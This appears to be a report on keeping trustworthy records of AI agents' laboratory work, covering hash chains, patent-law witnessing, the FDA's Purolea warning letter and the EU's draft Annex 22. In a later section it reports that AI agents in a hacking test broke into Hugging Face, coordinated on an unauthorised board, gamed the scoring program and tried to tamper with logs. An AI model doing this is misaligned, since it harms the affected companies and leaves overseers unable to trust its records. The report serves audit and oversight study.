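Saving a file under an existing name replaces its contents, which is how the third calibration script overwrote results.csv. Working notes are just as easy to overwrite. Suppose the agent saves a memory note that reads "leave out the 6 µg/mL standard" and in a later session changes it to "use all five standards." A reviewer who opened the note would see only the second instruction and be misled about what the agent relied on during the original run. They would need the log of the later session to discover the change.

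Git keeps a project's history, but some of its commands can discard work. A hard reset returns the project to an earlier commit and throws away uncommitted changes to the files Git tracks. A forced push replaces the history on a shared server with the user's local version, which may remove commits that colleagues could see. Outside Git, a recursive delete removes a folder and everything in it. Programmers have good reasons to use all of these commands, such as deleting temporary files or removing a password committed by accident.

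Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich searched their coding sessions for forced pushes, hard resets and recursive deletes. Of 355,942 logged actions, 1,148 (0.3%) matched a pattern for one of these commands. That is about one for every five sessions with a log, although some sessions probably had many and most had none.

The 0.3% figure covers commands, whether or not they caused a loss. It would include deleting a folder of temporary files that nobody needed, but not the third calibration script, which saved its file in the ordinary way. The figure therefore leaves out ordinary overwriting, which is probably the larger risk for a laboratory.

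Permissions protect earlier entries more reliably than telling the agent not to overwrite them, because compaction often drops such instructions. The laboratory can make the folder of instrument files read-only for the agent's account and set the shared Git server to refuse forced pushes. It can also have each script save its results under a new file name, such as results_1.csv for the first fit and results_3.csv for the third. The harness's log also needs protection, which the laboratory can provide by immediately copying each new line to storage that neither the analyst nor the agent can change.

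### Why adding lines is not enough

Codex CLI's session files are append-only, and so are many companies' audit trails. This means that the program writing the file only adds to it, but someone may still be able to change the file by other means.

In *What 21 CFR Part 11 §11.10(e) Actually Requires of an Audit Trail*, an opinion post on ISPE's blog, Buta writes that a typical quality management system stores its audit trail in a database table and only adds rows to it. But a database administrator, or anyone who has stolen an administrator's password, can change or delete a row directly, and the application would not detect the change. Buta thinks that if an inspector asked, most companies would have to say they wouldn't know that someone had altered a row.

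He argues that such a system does not meet the requirement for a "secure" audit trail, although he accepts that section 11.10(e) does not explicitly require the cryptographic remedy he recommends. He offers no inspection data, so his claim about most companies rests on his own experience. A drug company could reply that its trail is secure because the administrators have no stake in the test results and a second person oversees their access. That defence would not work for a session file on the analyst's own computer, because the person whose work is under review controls the record.

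### A chain of three entries

The remedy Buta recommends is a hash chain. A hash function is a procedure that turns any text or file into a short code, its fingerprint. The same content always gives the same fingerprint, and a change to even one character gives a different one. In a hash chain, the software calculates each entry's fingerprint from the entry's own content together with the fingerprint of the entry before it:

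*hₙ* = H(*entryₙ*, *hₙ₋₁*),

where H is the hash function and *hₙ* is the fingerprint of entry number *n*.

For *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) built a small logging program that works this way. It writes one line per event, containing a time, the content, the previous line's fingerprint and its own. The fingerprints are computed with SHA-256, a standard hash function. The first line has no predecessor, so the program uses the fixed word "GENESIS" in place of the previous fingerprint.

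SHA-256 is too laborious to work through by hand, but a much simpler rule shows how the chain works. Multiply the previous fingerprint by 7, add the result in hundredths of a µg/mL, and keep the last two digits. The starting value is 0, and a crash also counts as 0. The three calibration scripts would give this chain:

| Entry | Content | Previous fingerprint | Calculation | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
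| 1 | 4.62, fail | 0 | 7 × 0 + 462 = 462 | 62 |
| 2 | Crash | 62 | 7 × 62 + 0 = 434 | 34 |
| 3 | 4.97, pass | 34 | 7 × 34 + 497 = 735 | 35 |

If someone later changes the 4.62 in entry 1 to 4.97, a checking program recalculates the fingerprint as 97, finds 62 stored beside it and reports a mismatch. The forger could replace the 62 with 97, but entry 2 would still list 62 as the previous fingerprint. Correcting entry 2 changes its own fingerprint from 34 to 79, which no longer matches the one recorded in entry 3. To hide the change, the forger has to recalculate the fingerprint of every later entry, which changes the last one from 35 to 50.

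Deleting an entry from the middle also breaks the chain. If the crash entry were deleted, entry 3 would still give 34 as the previous fingerprint, but the entry now before it would have 62.

The two-digit rule would be useless in practice, because 4.62 and 5.62 give the same fingerprint. SHA-256 produces a 64-character code, and nobody has yet found two different inputs that give the same code. The code is also calculated from the whole entry, including the time and the text, rather than from a single number.

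Buta describes several ways in which a chain can go wrong even though nobody has tampered with it:

- **Two programs write at once.** Both read 34 as the latest fingerprint, and both add an entry that follows it. The chain then forks. An agent with several subagents could easily cause this, so the software has to make each writer wait its turn.
- **The same entry has two spellings.** If one program writes the time before the result and another writes them the other way round, the fingerprints differ although the information is the same. The software therefore has to put every entry into one fixed form before calculating its fingerprint.
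- **The log is older than the chain.** A company could calculate fingerprints for its old entries, but these would only show what the entries contained on the day of the calculation. Buta recommends leaving old entries unchained and documenting the date on which the chain starts.

He also recommends giving inspectors a function that checks the whole chain and reports the first break. A company could run the same check every night and investigate any mismatch while people still remember the work.

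### What a chain cannot prove

A chain can show that an entry has changed, but it cannot prevent the change or recover the original. Nobody can work backwards from a SHA-256 fingerprint to the text. If the check failed on entry 1, the laboratory would know that someone had altered it but would need a second copy to learn that it once contained 4.62. The correction rule requires the original to stay readable, so a chained log without a backup could still violate that rule.

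A chain also covers only the events that reached it. If the analyst ran the first script in a session with logging turned off, an unbroken chain could begin with the third. Ojewale and colleagues say that replaying their chain shows the timeline is complete "relative to the stored log", which may not include all the work. A chain does not show that its entries are true either. If the agent falsely wrote "all five standards fitted" into a chained log, the chain would preserve that entry unchanged.

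Someone can also remove entries from the end, because entries 1 and 2 form a valid chain without entry 3. The documentation for *arcaeon ledger*, a small logging tool, describes this weakness. It matters most when the last entry records an unwelcome result. If a batch passed on the first run and failed when the agent repeated the calculation, deleting the last entry would leave a valid chain containing only the pass.

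The most serious limit of a hash chain is that anyone who can write to the whole file can rebuild it. A hash function uses no secret, so the forger in the example needs only a few lines of code to recalculate all the fingerprints and produce a consistent chain ending in 50. The forgery can be detected only if someone outside the forger's control already holds the original last fingerprint, 35. Holding that fingerprint also makes it possible to detect entries removed from the end, since the shortened chain would no longer contain it.

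Ojewale and colleagues suggest lodging fingerprints with an external timestamping service, which acts as a kind of witness. Buta suggests signing the latest fingerprint every day with a key kept offline or using a trusted source of time. A daily interval suits a quality management system that runs for years, but an agent can finish a calibration in minutes. If a fingerprint is lodged only at 18:00, anyone could rewrite a morning's run that afternoon. A laboratory would do better to lodge one when each session ends, before the analyst reads the result. The fingerprint does not reveal the contents, so the laboratory doesn't have to hand over any data.

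### A notebook that the agent can only add to

*K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a free research assistant designed with these problems in mind. It runs on a scientist's own computer with whatever language model the scientist chooses. K-Dense, the company behind it, had earlier tested nine models on scientific requests and found that overclaiming was the most common fault, appearing in 31.4% of its assessments. The company therefore gave the assistant two records, only one of which the agent writes.

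The agent writes the notebook as it works. Each entry is a hypothesis, method, observation, decision or note, and it can cite files in the project. According to Brueckner and colleagues, nothing in the notebook's history is erased. To correct an entry, the agent adds a new one that replaces it. The old entry stays in place, struck through, and the two link to each other. This is close to the single-line correction in a paper notebook. The scientist's own comments go into a separate file, so they cannot alter the agent's entries. But Brueckner and colleagues do not mention requiring a reason for each correction, as the GLP rule does.

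An observation can be linked to a hypothesis as supporting or refuting it, and the notebook displays the hypothesis as open, supported or refuted based on the most recent such link. If the hypothesis in the calibration run were that the sample meets the 4.8 µg/mL limit, the notebook would show it as refuted after the first fit and as supported after the third. Both observations would remain, but someone who checked only the status would see the pass. A regulated laboratory would need the status to stay unresolved until someone had investigated the failure.

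The application writes the second record, a log, by observing the agent's actions. For each action, it adds a line with the tool and its inputs, the time, the model, and the files read or written, with a SHA-256 fingerprint for each file. Commands are harder to track than the editing tool because a script can change any file, so the application compares the working folder before and after each command. If it cannot tell which of two neighbouring commands changed a file, it labels the link "inferred" instead of "observed". If the only evidence for a link is the model's own statement, the application permanently labels it "declared".

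If the agent had cited results.csv in a notebook entry after the first fit, the application would flag the citation once the third script overwrote the file, because the entry would be older than the current version. The log would show that two scripts had written the file and that the two versions had different fingerprints. It would not contain the old file, so a reviewer would have to find 4.62 in the saved conversation.

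### How secure the two records are

The agent has no tool for writing to the log, but it can run commands. Brueckner and colleagues warn that these commands run with the scientist's permissions, so the operating system will not stop the agent from reading saved passwords. By the same reasoning, a command could alter the log, which is a plain-text file in the project folder. The paper describes no safeguard against this. The scientist could also alter the log.

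A hash chain with an outside copy of the last fingerprint would expose a change to an earlier entry. The paper's title calls the assistant's notebook "hash-chained", but the text describes fingerprints of files and never mentions entries that contain the previous entry's fingerprint. The code is public, so a laboratory could check what the software does before relying on it.

Brueckner and colleagues also compared the assistant with two commercial platforms, Anthropic's Claude Science and Phylo's Biomni Lab. Each system received the same 20 research prompts once, with no follow-up. The language model Grok 4.5 then scored the resulting files for scientific quality and for research execution, meaning how well someone else could regenerate and trace the work.

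| Measure | K-Dense BYOK | Claude Science | Biomni Lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific quality, share of points | 86.0% | 74.8% | 64.9% |
| Research execution, share of points | 64.5% | 26.0% | 38.3% |
| Prompts with the highest execution score | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompts where the files included a record of the software environment | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The developers designed and ran the test and scored it with a judge they chose, which they acknowledge as its main weakness. The judge scored each set of files only once and could infer which platform had produced it. K-Dense BYOK and Claude Science used the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the difference between them probably comes more from the surrounding software than from the model. But the test covered only the delivered files, and Anthropic's documentation describes an environment record inside Claude Science, so a record may have existed that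 the judge never saw.

More importantly for record keeping, the test did not examine the notebook or the log. The environment records that earned points were files the agent had written, and the log does not capture the software environment. The scores are therefore evidence that the assistant delivers more reproducible work, but they do not show whether someone could detect an overwritten result from its records.

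### Gaps the developers admit

Brueckner and colleagues consider the missing software environment the most important gap. The log does not store the versions of Python or its libraries, or the random seeds that determine the results of calculations involving chance. If a later release of the curve-fitting library gave 4.93 instead of 4.97, a reader could confirm from the log that the data files had not changed but could not tell which release produced the original figure.

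The log can also miss an overwritten file. The application calculates a new fingerprint only when it finds a change in a file's size or modification time. Replacing 4.62 with 4.97 leaves the size the same, so a program that also reset the modification time would go undetected. A command that finishes before the application has completed its first survey of the folder can go unrecorded too. And because the application observes a command's effects and not its internal steps, a script that saved one result and replaced it a second later would appear to have saved only the last.

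The application does not fingerprint files larger than 512 MB, and it stores only a shortened preview of any tool input longer than 4 KB, a limit that a long analysis script could easily exceed. It marks the affected step in each case, so a reviewer at least knows that something is missing.

The application reconstructs the work of specialists (its name for subagents) from their own records after they finish. It does this only one level deep, so if a specialist hands work to another specialist, neither the log nor the notebook includes the second one's work. The log also omits jobs run on rented cloud machines. A laboratory that sent its calibration fits to the cloud would have to keep the job records and printed output from those machines and separately protect them from overwriting.

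## What could a witness attest about an agent's work?

If someone outside the laboratory holds the last fingerprint of the calibration log, a reviewer can confirm that nobody has altered the log since. The fingerprint does not show that the scripts in the log ever ran. Notebook practice relies on a witness for that kind of assurance, but a witness's signature can certify four different acts:

- **Existence:** the page existed when the witness signed it.
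- **Reading:** the witness read the page and understood it.
- **Observation:** the witness watched the work.
- **Repetition:** the witness did the work again and got the same result.

Most notebook witnesses sign under the words "read and understood". American patent judges have had to decide how much that proves.

### Signatures that proved only a date

Stephen Hahn and Robert Kirchhoff of Dow Chemical and Pui Wong of Shell claimed the same plastic. Wong's effective filing date was 23 December 1985, and Dow filed later. American patents then went to the first person to invent, so Hahn could still win by proving that he had made the plastic before Wong filed. But the law required corroboration of an inventor's own testimony, meaning evidence that did not come from the inventor.

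In *Hahn et al. v. Wong* (1989), Hahn submitted notebook pages, plots from his chemical analyses and sworn statements by two Dow colleagues. William Harris swore that he had read and understood one page, and David Hughes swore the same about pages in two notebooks. The patent office's Board of Patent Appeals and Interferences found the evidence inadequate because neither man explained how he could know that Hahn had done the work. Neither man stated when he had read the pages, either. Pages attached to Hughes's statement were stamped 10 October 1984, but the board would not accept a date that no witness had sworn to.

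Hahn lost again in the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals. *A Critique Of Recent Opinions Of The Federal Circuit In Patent Interferences* (Gholz, 1991) quotes the court's finding that the colleagues' statements "established only that those pages existed on a certain date". Hahn had also argued that the plots were independent evidence, but the court held that somebody other than the inventor had to explain what the plots showed, and neither colleague had.

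The board's decision quotes a 1959 ruling on why the law is stricter than science. Scientists accept each other's reports on faith and correct them later if necessary. If courts did the same, people with much to gain would be tempted to fabricate records. The ruling suggested that a research scientist work in the same laboratory as another scientist, as some companies already required.

### A notebook whose author never testified

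The Federal Circuit, in *Medichem, S.A. v. Rolabo, S.L.* (2006), dealt with notebooks that nobody had witnessed. Two drug manufacturers in Barcelona had patented overlapping processes for making loratadine, the active ingredient of the allergy medicine Claritin. Rolabo had the earlier filing date, so Medichem had to prove that it had carried out the process in the spring of 1996. It had three main pieces of evidence besides its inventors' testimony:

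- Dated spectra, which identified a sample as loratadine. The court accepted the identification, but the patent covered a way of making loratadine, and the spectra did not show how anyone had made the sample.
- The inventors' own notebooks. Nobody had witnessed them, and inventors cannot corroborate one another, so they had minimal value.
- The notebook of Lola Casas, a laboratory worker who was not an inventor. This could have been independent evidence, but she had not signed it and did not testify. One of the inventors said that she and Casas wrote in each other's notebooks, so the court had to rely on an inventor to identify which entries were Casas's.

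Medichem had also admitted fraudulently backdating documents about earlier work. The trial judge thought this was mainly a late attempt to cover up its failure to meet regulatory requirements and still ruled for Medichem. The Federal Circuit reversed that ruling, holding that the evidence as a whole could not corroborate the inventors' account.

The court repeated an earlier ruling that a company need not produce an "over-the-shoulder observer" if it has enough independent circumstantial evidence. It also said that a court may give an inventor's notebook whatever weight it deserves, but that an unwitnessed notebook cannot prove on its own that the inventor completed the work.

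Judges require less evidence to corroborate an idea than to corroborate a finished experiment. In Brown v. Barbacid, the Federal Circuit accepted a colleague's testimony, together with the notebooks, as corroboration that a researcher had conceived an invention, but the court found the same testimony too vague to show that he had made it work.

### What the 2013 change left in place

The loratadine case would have been much simpler under the first-inventor-to-file system, which the America Invents Act applied to applications filed from 16 March 2013. Rolabo's effective filing date was 26 February 1997 and Medichem's was 30 May 1997, so Rolabo would have come first regardless of any notebook evidence about 1996.

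Witnesses still matter in several kinds of dispute, including those over patents from older applications, which remain under the old rules and will mostly have expired by 2033. Morgan Lewis' *Federal Circuit* (2023), a law firm's bulletin, describes one such dispute, Dionex v. Agilent, in which the court accepted the testimony of several witnesses as corroboration even though there were few documents.

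Corroboration also matters when people disagree about who should be named as an inventor on a patent. The Medichem opinion cites a 2006 case in which unwitnessed notebooks could not support a researcher's claim to be a co-inventor. Someone who says that an earlier filer took the invention from them has to prove that they had it first, and a witnessed notebook would help. Courts also require corroboration when a challenger tries to invalidate a patent with testimony that the invention existed before it.

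A laboratory that never expects such a dispute has less reason to collect witness signatures than it had in 1985. Drug companies still need a second signature for a different reason.

### The second person in a drug laboratory

Section 211.194(a) requires two signatures on a laboratory test. The person who performed the test signs and dates it under paragraph (7), and a second person signs under paragraph (8) to show that the original records were reviewed.

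The second signature certifies that a reviewer has read the record and looked for mistakes and missing data, whereas a notebook witness only has to understand the page. The FDA expects companies to design their systems so that reviewers can easily detect errors, omissions and aberrant results. The reviewer does not have to watch the test or repeat it.

Manufacturing rules come closer to requiring observation. Under section 211.101(d), one person adds each ingredient to a batch and a second person verifies it. If automated equipment adds the ingredient, one person verifies it. This allowance does not cover laboratory records, which a second person must still review.

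When an analyst delegates a calculation to an agent, the safer reading is that the analyst signs under paragraph (7), as someone who used software to do a test, and a colleague reviews the records under paragraph (8). If the analyst instead signed as the second person, having checked the agent's work, nobody would have signed as the person who performed the test, because an agent cannot sign under Part 11.

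### Four statements about the calibration run

A colleague who countersigned the calibration run could truthfully make any of these invented statements, depending on what they had done.

| Act | Statement | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | "This session file existed by 15:10 on 6 October." | Whether the scripts ran, and whether there were earlier sessions |
| Reading | "I read the three scripts and their output. The third script leaves out the 6 µg/mL standard." | Whether the log is genuine, and whether the readings are the ones the instrument took |
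| Observation | "I watched the scripts run and saw 4.62 appear before 4.97." | Whether the analyst had tried the calculation before |
| Repetition | "I ran the third script on the same readings and got 4.97." | Whether anyone had a good reason to leave out the standard |

None of the four statements means that the batch passed. "Reviewed" alone could mean any of them, so the laboratory should print the full statement beside the signature.

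### A date from an outside service

A trusted timestamping service can certify, without a human witness, that a session file existed by a given time. The laboratory's software calculates the file's fingerprint and sends only the fingerprint to the service. The service adds the time, signs the two together with its own key and returns the result. Years later, anyone with the file can recalculate the fingerprint and check it against the signed copy.

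A public log does the same job by publishing fingerprints in a list that many outsiders copy, so nobody could remove or change an entry without being noticed. Either method would make backdating of the kind Medichem admitted much harder, because the laboratory does not control the clock. The dates in Git are weaker evidence, since Git takes them from the computer that makes the commit. Fujimura's system tags each draft in Git and lists the fingerprints of its files, but the tags alone prove the order of events only to someone who trusts the computer they came from.

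A valid timestamp does not show that the file is the only version. An analyst could stamp two calibration plans on Monday, one using five standards and the other using four, then run both on Tuesday and show the reviewer only the plan that gives a pass. To prevent this, the laboratory could send every stamp through one account and have the reviewer check all of them.

### Someone who reads the record

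Unlike a timestamp, a human witness can attest to understanding the work. According to the patent law firm Oblon, the ruling in Genise v. Desautels requires that someone who has personally evaluated a program's code corroborate its contents. For an agent's work, the equivalent is a witness who reads the scripts and their output instead of the closing message.

Reading a log is also less reliable than a signature makes it look, as tests by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues showed. A laboratory can make the review more useful by having the reviewer record something that only a reader of the log would know, such as the number of fits the agent ran and the result of each.

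The reviewer must also be independent of the work. The patent rule that one co-inventor cannot corroborate another applies well to agents. If a main agent tells a subagent that the 6 µg/mL standard was prepared wrongly, and the subagent repeats this in its report, the second report adds no evidence. A statement from an analyst who knows only what the agent said adds none either.

### The harness as observer

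A person could watch an agent work, but few people do. The harness is the nearest substitute, because its log does not depend on what the agent later writes. The log is close to what the patent office wanted from Hahn's colleagues, a factual account of acts they had "performed or observed".

Fujimura's study shows why it helps to have a record from outside the agent. In three of his five runs, the agent's conversation was compacted, and the agent then mistook a message it had already answered for a new one, so it extended its own deadline by up to 260 seconds. Fujimura took all his times from the records of a separate management agent, which had started and resumed the sessions from its own workspace.

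Neither the harness nor the agent can testify, however. An agent's log without a witness resembles Casas's notebook, because it records somebody else's work but nobody can vouch for it. A system administrator could partly make up for this by certifying that logging was on, that the agent's account could not write to the log and that the file came from the analyst's session. Someone would also have to explain the entries to an inspector or court, as Hahn's colleagues failed to do for his plots.

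The harness can also record only what passes through it. If an agent tells a robot to dispense 2 mL of solution, the harness can record the command and the robot's reply, but not the liquid dispensed. The laboratory would need a balance reading or a camera image to know what went into the tube. The spectra in Medichem had the opposite gap, since they identified the substance in the sample but not the process that made it.

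### Investigators who arrived afterwards

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to investigate. The investigators had not witnessed the attack, so they depended on the records that the agents left and OpenAI kept.

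The three worked at OpenAI for six days in total, according to the opening of their report, which beSpacific (2026) reposted. They mostly examined the week from 7 to 13 July. One of them, Greenblatt (2026), notes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI had set this period as the scope. The findings therefore reveal less about earlier incidents in training or the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. Except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, according to the report.

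noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. An outsider who reads a log can therefore certify what it contains, but needs other evidence to show that the events it records happened.

Even so, the investigators reached specific conclusions. Greenblatt reports that about 1,200 agents, running in separate sandboxes, used a message board that nobody had authorised. Within four hours, agents had developed a cheat that worked throughout ExploitGym. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting cheats, which sometimes included trying to tamper with logs. The investigators also reconstructed a motive, which according to noze was to understand how the scoring program worked. A motive is harder to establish than an action because investigators have to interpret the agents'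 text.

A commenter on the forum thread *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* criticised OpenAI for its very restrictive terms of access. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes. A laboratory that hires an outside reviewer has the same problem on a smaller scale, because a reviewer who sees only the sessions the company selects cannot certify that the record is complete.

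### Running the code again

A calculation is easier to repeat than a chemical experiment. In Fujimura's five runs, the research agents worked on each first draft for 6.5 to 11.7 hours. The reviewing agent then took 20 to 73 minutes to rerun the study, check the records and write its review. It reproduced the reported numbers every time. In run 018, the regenerated paper and list of claims matched the submitted files byte for byte, and refitting seven models reproduced the saved predictions exactly.

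This worked partly because the research agent had saved each request to another model together with the reply, so the command that regenerated the numbers made no new AI calls. If a script instead queries a live database or downloads a public data set, the answer may differ next year even though nobody made a mistake. The laboratory should therefore save a copy of such data with the code, and the person who repeats the work should record the date and versions used.

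Rerunning the agent can be useful, but it would not show what the agent did in the original session. Given the same prompt, it might keep all five standards this time and report 4.62. Rerunning the saved script shows that the script gives 4.97, but not that the agent ran it that day.

An exact repeat also reproduces any mistake in the method. Most of the reviewer's main findings in Fujimura's runs concerned interpretation. In run 016, for example, the same database supplied both the true answers and the labels the study used to audit them. In run 014, the correction under test had so little to correct that its lack of effect was largely predictable. Rerunning the code would not have revealed either problem.

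A colleague who wants to test the calibration result should therefore start from the instrument readings and the company's written method, without using the agent's script. With five standards, the colleague would get 4.62 and see the disagreement. Measuring the sample again would test even more, if some remains and has not degraded.

### A second model as reviewer

A second AI model can rerun the code and read a log too long for a person, so laboratories will be tempted to use one as the witness. Using a model from a different company, as Fujimura did, makes shared mistakes less likely but doesn't rule them out. He also had two other models review the final papers, and the table gives their average scores.

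| Reviewer | Material | Verifiability (1 to 5) | Overall score (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | First drafts, code and records | 5.0 | None given |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Final papers and web search | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Muse Wonder | Final papers and web search | 2.8 | 4.1 |

Gemini and Muse reviewed the same papers, and their overall scores differed by 1.3 points on average. When the same model reviewed a paper twice, its two scores differed by 0.4 points for Gemini and 0.6 for Muse, so the choice of reviewer mattered more than chance variation between reviews. On run 015, Gemini asked for minor revisions both times, while Muse recommended rejection once and major revisions once. The FDA forbids laboratories from retesting a sample until it passes and discarding the failing result, and a laboratory that tried both models and kept only the more favorable review would be doing something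 similar.

Fujimura did not calibrate the scores against human judgments, so it is unclear whether Gemini was too lenient or Muse too harsh. Other 2026 studies suggest that leniency is the more common error. The model in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's check accepted far more of the agents' claims than a person did, and confident closing language swayed the models in Advani's test. Checking each claim against the log, as Yang and colleagues' detector does, may reduce the problem.

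The rerun is the most dependable part of a model's review because an ordinary program can compare the regenerated file with the original, so the result does not depend on the model's opinion. But the reviewing model's account of the rerun is another work report, and it could include a match that never happened. The laboratory should also keep the reviewing model's action log, and a person should open the comparison before signing.

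A witness could write, for example, "A second model reran the three scripts and flagged the missing standard. I checked the comparison and read the output of all three." This statement certifies that a person read the output and that software reran the scripts, and an inspector could check both claims against the logs.

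## How do regulators treat records made with AI agents?

No regulator appears to have published rules specifically for the logs of AI agents, so it is unclear whether an inspector would accept them, even if a colleague has countersigned them. The closest official statement is a warning letter that the FDA sent to a small company in Michigan in April 2026, which concerns documents that agents drafted rather than their logs. The other relevant rules either do not mention agents or are still drafts.

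### The Purolea letter

The FDA inspected Purolea Cosmetics Lab from 28 to 30 October 2025. The company made homeopathic drugs, including products labelled for shingles and genital herpes. The FDA's warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), reports insects, filth and leaves in the facility. The company had also released products without microbial testing, and its quality unit had not ensured that anyone reviewed batch records before release.

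Purolea told FDA investigators that it used AI agents to help it comply with the agency's regulations. The agents had created its drug specifications, procedures and master production or control records. A product's master production record is the template from which staff prepare the record of each batch. The FDA found that the company had not adequately reviewed these documents and cited section 211.22(c), which makes the quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting procedures and specifications.

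The investigators also told Purolea that it had distributed drugs without process validation, the evidence that a manufacturing process reliably gives the intended product. The company replied that it did not know about this legal requirement because its AI agent had never mentioned it.

Purolea had stopped making drugs when the FDA sent its warning letter. If it starts again and uses AI for CGMP work, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent". ECA's *Use of AI Agents leads to the first FDA Warning Letter*, a trade summary, calls this "human-in-the-loop" oversight, but the FDA's condition is narrower. An analyst who glanced at the agent's draft would be a human in the loop but would lack the quality unit's authority to approve it.

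The law firm bulletin *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (DLA Piper, 2026) describes the FDA's letter to Purolea as the first to cite a manufacturer for improper reliance on AI. An attorney quoted in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) did not think the letter meant that the agency opposes AI. The wording supports that view, since the FDA allows companies to use AI as an aid in creating documents if they review the results. Purolea would have broken the same rule if a consultant had written the procedures and nobody had checked them.

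### Instructions and records of work

Purolea's agents wrote instructions for future work. A specification might set the 4.8 µg/mL limit in the calibration run, and a procedure might tell the analyst to fit five standards. An action log records work already done, such as the first script's result of 4.62. The quality unit reviews a procedure by comparing it with the regulations and the science, but to review a log it has to find out what the agent did and whether the log is complete.

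The letter therefore settles who must review an agent's draft but provides little guidance on logs. The FDA does not mention Part 11, audit trails, or whether Purolea saved its sessions with the agents. The unreviewed batch records documented completed work, but the FDA does not connect them with AI.

"Any output" could include an agent's work report. If a company used the calibration report to release a batch, a cautious quality unit would approve the report first. Requiring the same approval for every line of the log would be a stretch, because the harness writes the log and the FDA lets companies review some audit trails according to risk. A warning letter is addressed to one company about its own violations, so other companies can learn from it how the FDA thinks but cannot treat it as a regulation.

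A saved log of the session would not have helped Purolea. It might have proved that the agent never mentioned process validation, but the company had to know the rule whatever the agent told it.

### The American rules on electronic records

Part 11 dates from 1997 and does not mention AI. It applies to an agent's log if the company relies on the log as a record that FDA regulations require. The company must then follow Part 11's rules on audit trails and signatures.

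Part 11 does not ban generative models, such as the language models behind agents, but section 11.10(a) requires companies to validate their systems for accuracy, reliability and consistent performance. An agent that writes a new script for each calibration would be hard to validate. The harness's logging is easier to validate because it is ordinary software that should record the same event the same way every time. A company could therefore have a validated log of an agent's work without being able to validate the agent's calculations.

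The FDA has proposed a different approach, according to *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026). Under the agency's January 2025 draft guidance, a company would assess in seven steps whether an AI model is credible for one defined use. Because this assessment is of the model itself, the company would still need a record of what even a credible model did on a particular day.

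### Europe's drafts for manufacturers

The European Union's guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP) covers documentation in Chapter 4 and computerised systems in Annex 11. In July 2025, the European Commission and PIC/S, an organisation through which medicines inspectorates coordinate their rules, consulted on revisions to both and on a new Annex 22 about AI.

Chapter 4, Annex 11 and Annex 22 were due to be finished together, but the date has moved. In February 2026, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) expected to publish Annex 22, which had received about 1,300 comments, by the end of the year (EMA, 2026, notes of a meeting with industry). By April, regulators had finished reviewing the comments on Chapter 4 and Annex 22 but still had about 2,900 on Annex 11 to examine in detail (Paris, 2026, *European GMP Regulations*). EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026)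 sets the last quarter of 2026 as the target for sending all three final texts to the Commission. The latest official estimate for publishing Annex 22 is early 2027 (EMA, 2026, *Final Minutes* of a June meeting).

Annex 22 was still a draft on 4 November 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. Until the new texts take effect, the existing Chapter 4 and Annex 11 apply. Under the 2011 Annex 11, companies should consider, according to risk, a system-generated audit trail, and they should document the reason for changing or deleting relevant data.

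The revised Chapter 4 makes risk-based data governance a central requirement and clarifies the rules for electronic records and signatures, according to GMP Publishing's *EU GMP Guide*. The chapter covers documents in every format, so it would presumably cover an agent's session file too.

Veterinary manufacturers have had to follow an EU regulation with an annex on computerised systems and data integrity since 16 July 2026, according to Mondaq's *A New Regulatory Landscape For Veterinary Manufacturers*. The regulation turns many recommendations in the old guide into legal duties.

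### A proposed ban on generative models in critical work

The draft Annex 22 published by PIC/S covers AI in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It permits only models that do not change during use and always give the same output for the same input. Generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications". Companies may use them for other work if qualified staff check that the output is suitable.

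The calibration run decides whether a company can release a batch, so it would almost certainly count as critical. Under the draft, an agent could not do the calculation, no matter how good its log was. But a company could probably validate a calibration script that an agent wrote and then run it without the agent. The script would be an ordinary program, which Annex 11 covers. The quality unit would still have to approve any procedure the agent drafted, as in the Purolea case.

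For the models it permits, the draft would require the company to log a confidence score for each prediction and record the features of the data that led to it. When a model only advises a person and the company has tested it less, clause 3.3 would require the model's documented purpose to include that person's responsibility. The company would then have to monitor the person's training and consistency as it would for any manual task. Clause 10.5 would also require records of the person's reviews, which may have to cover every output.

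These rules suit a model that makes one prediction at a time, such as whether a tablet is cracked. They do not cover the sequence of tool calls in an agent's log, and Drapeau points out that the word "agent" does not appear in the draft. He also argues that four of its controls would be hard to apply to language models even if regulators dropped the ban:

- **Independent test data.** A company cannot show that its test cases were absent from the training data if it cannot inspect that data.
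- **Explanations.** When a language model explains its answer, the explanation is more generated text and may not describe how the model reached the answer.
- **Confidence scores.** The probability that a model assigns to its next word does not measure whether a statement is true.
- **Control of changes.** The supplier may change the model or its instructions without the manufacturer noticing.

The last problem affects the log most directly, because neither Penkov and Shen's audit trail nor Sharif's proposed format requires the model version.

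### How much human review can replace

Drapeau argues that the draft already contains the answer for language models, since under clauses 3.3 and 10.5 human control should increase when there is less assurance about the model. He proposes that companies qualify a person to use a particular version of a system for a particular task, and reassess the qualification if the person, version or task changes. Companies would test whether the person can spot a fabricated reference or an altered fact under realistic time pressure.

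Such a test would be needed because participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies often accepted wrong answers. A company that tested its model less because a person checks the output could have signed records of reviews that don't reliably catch errors.

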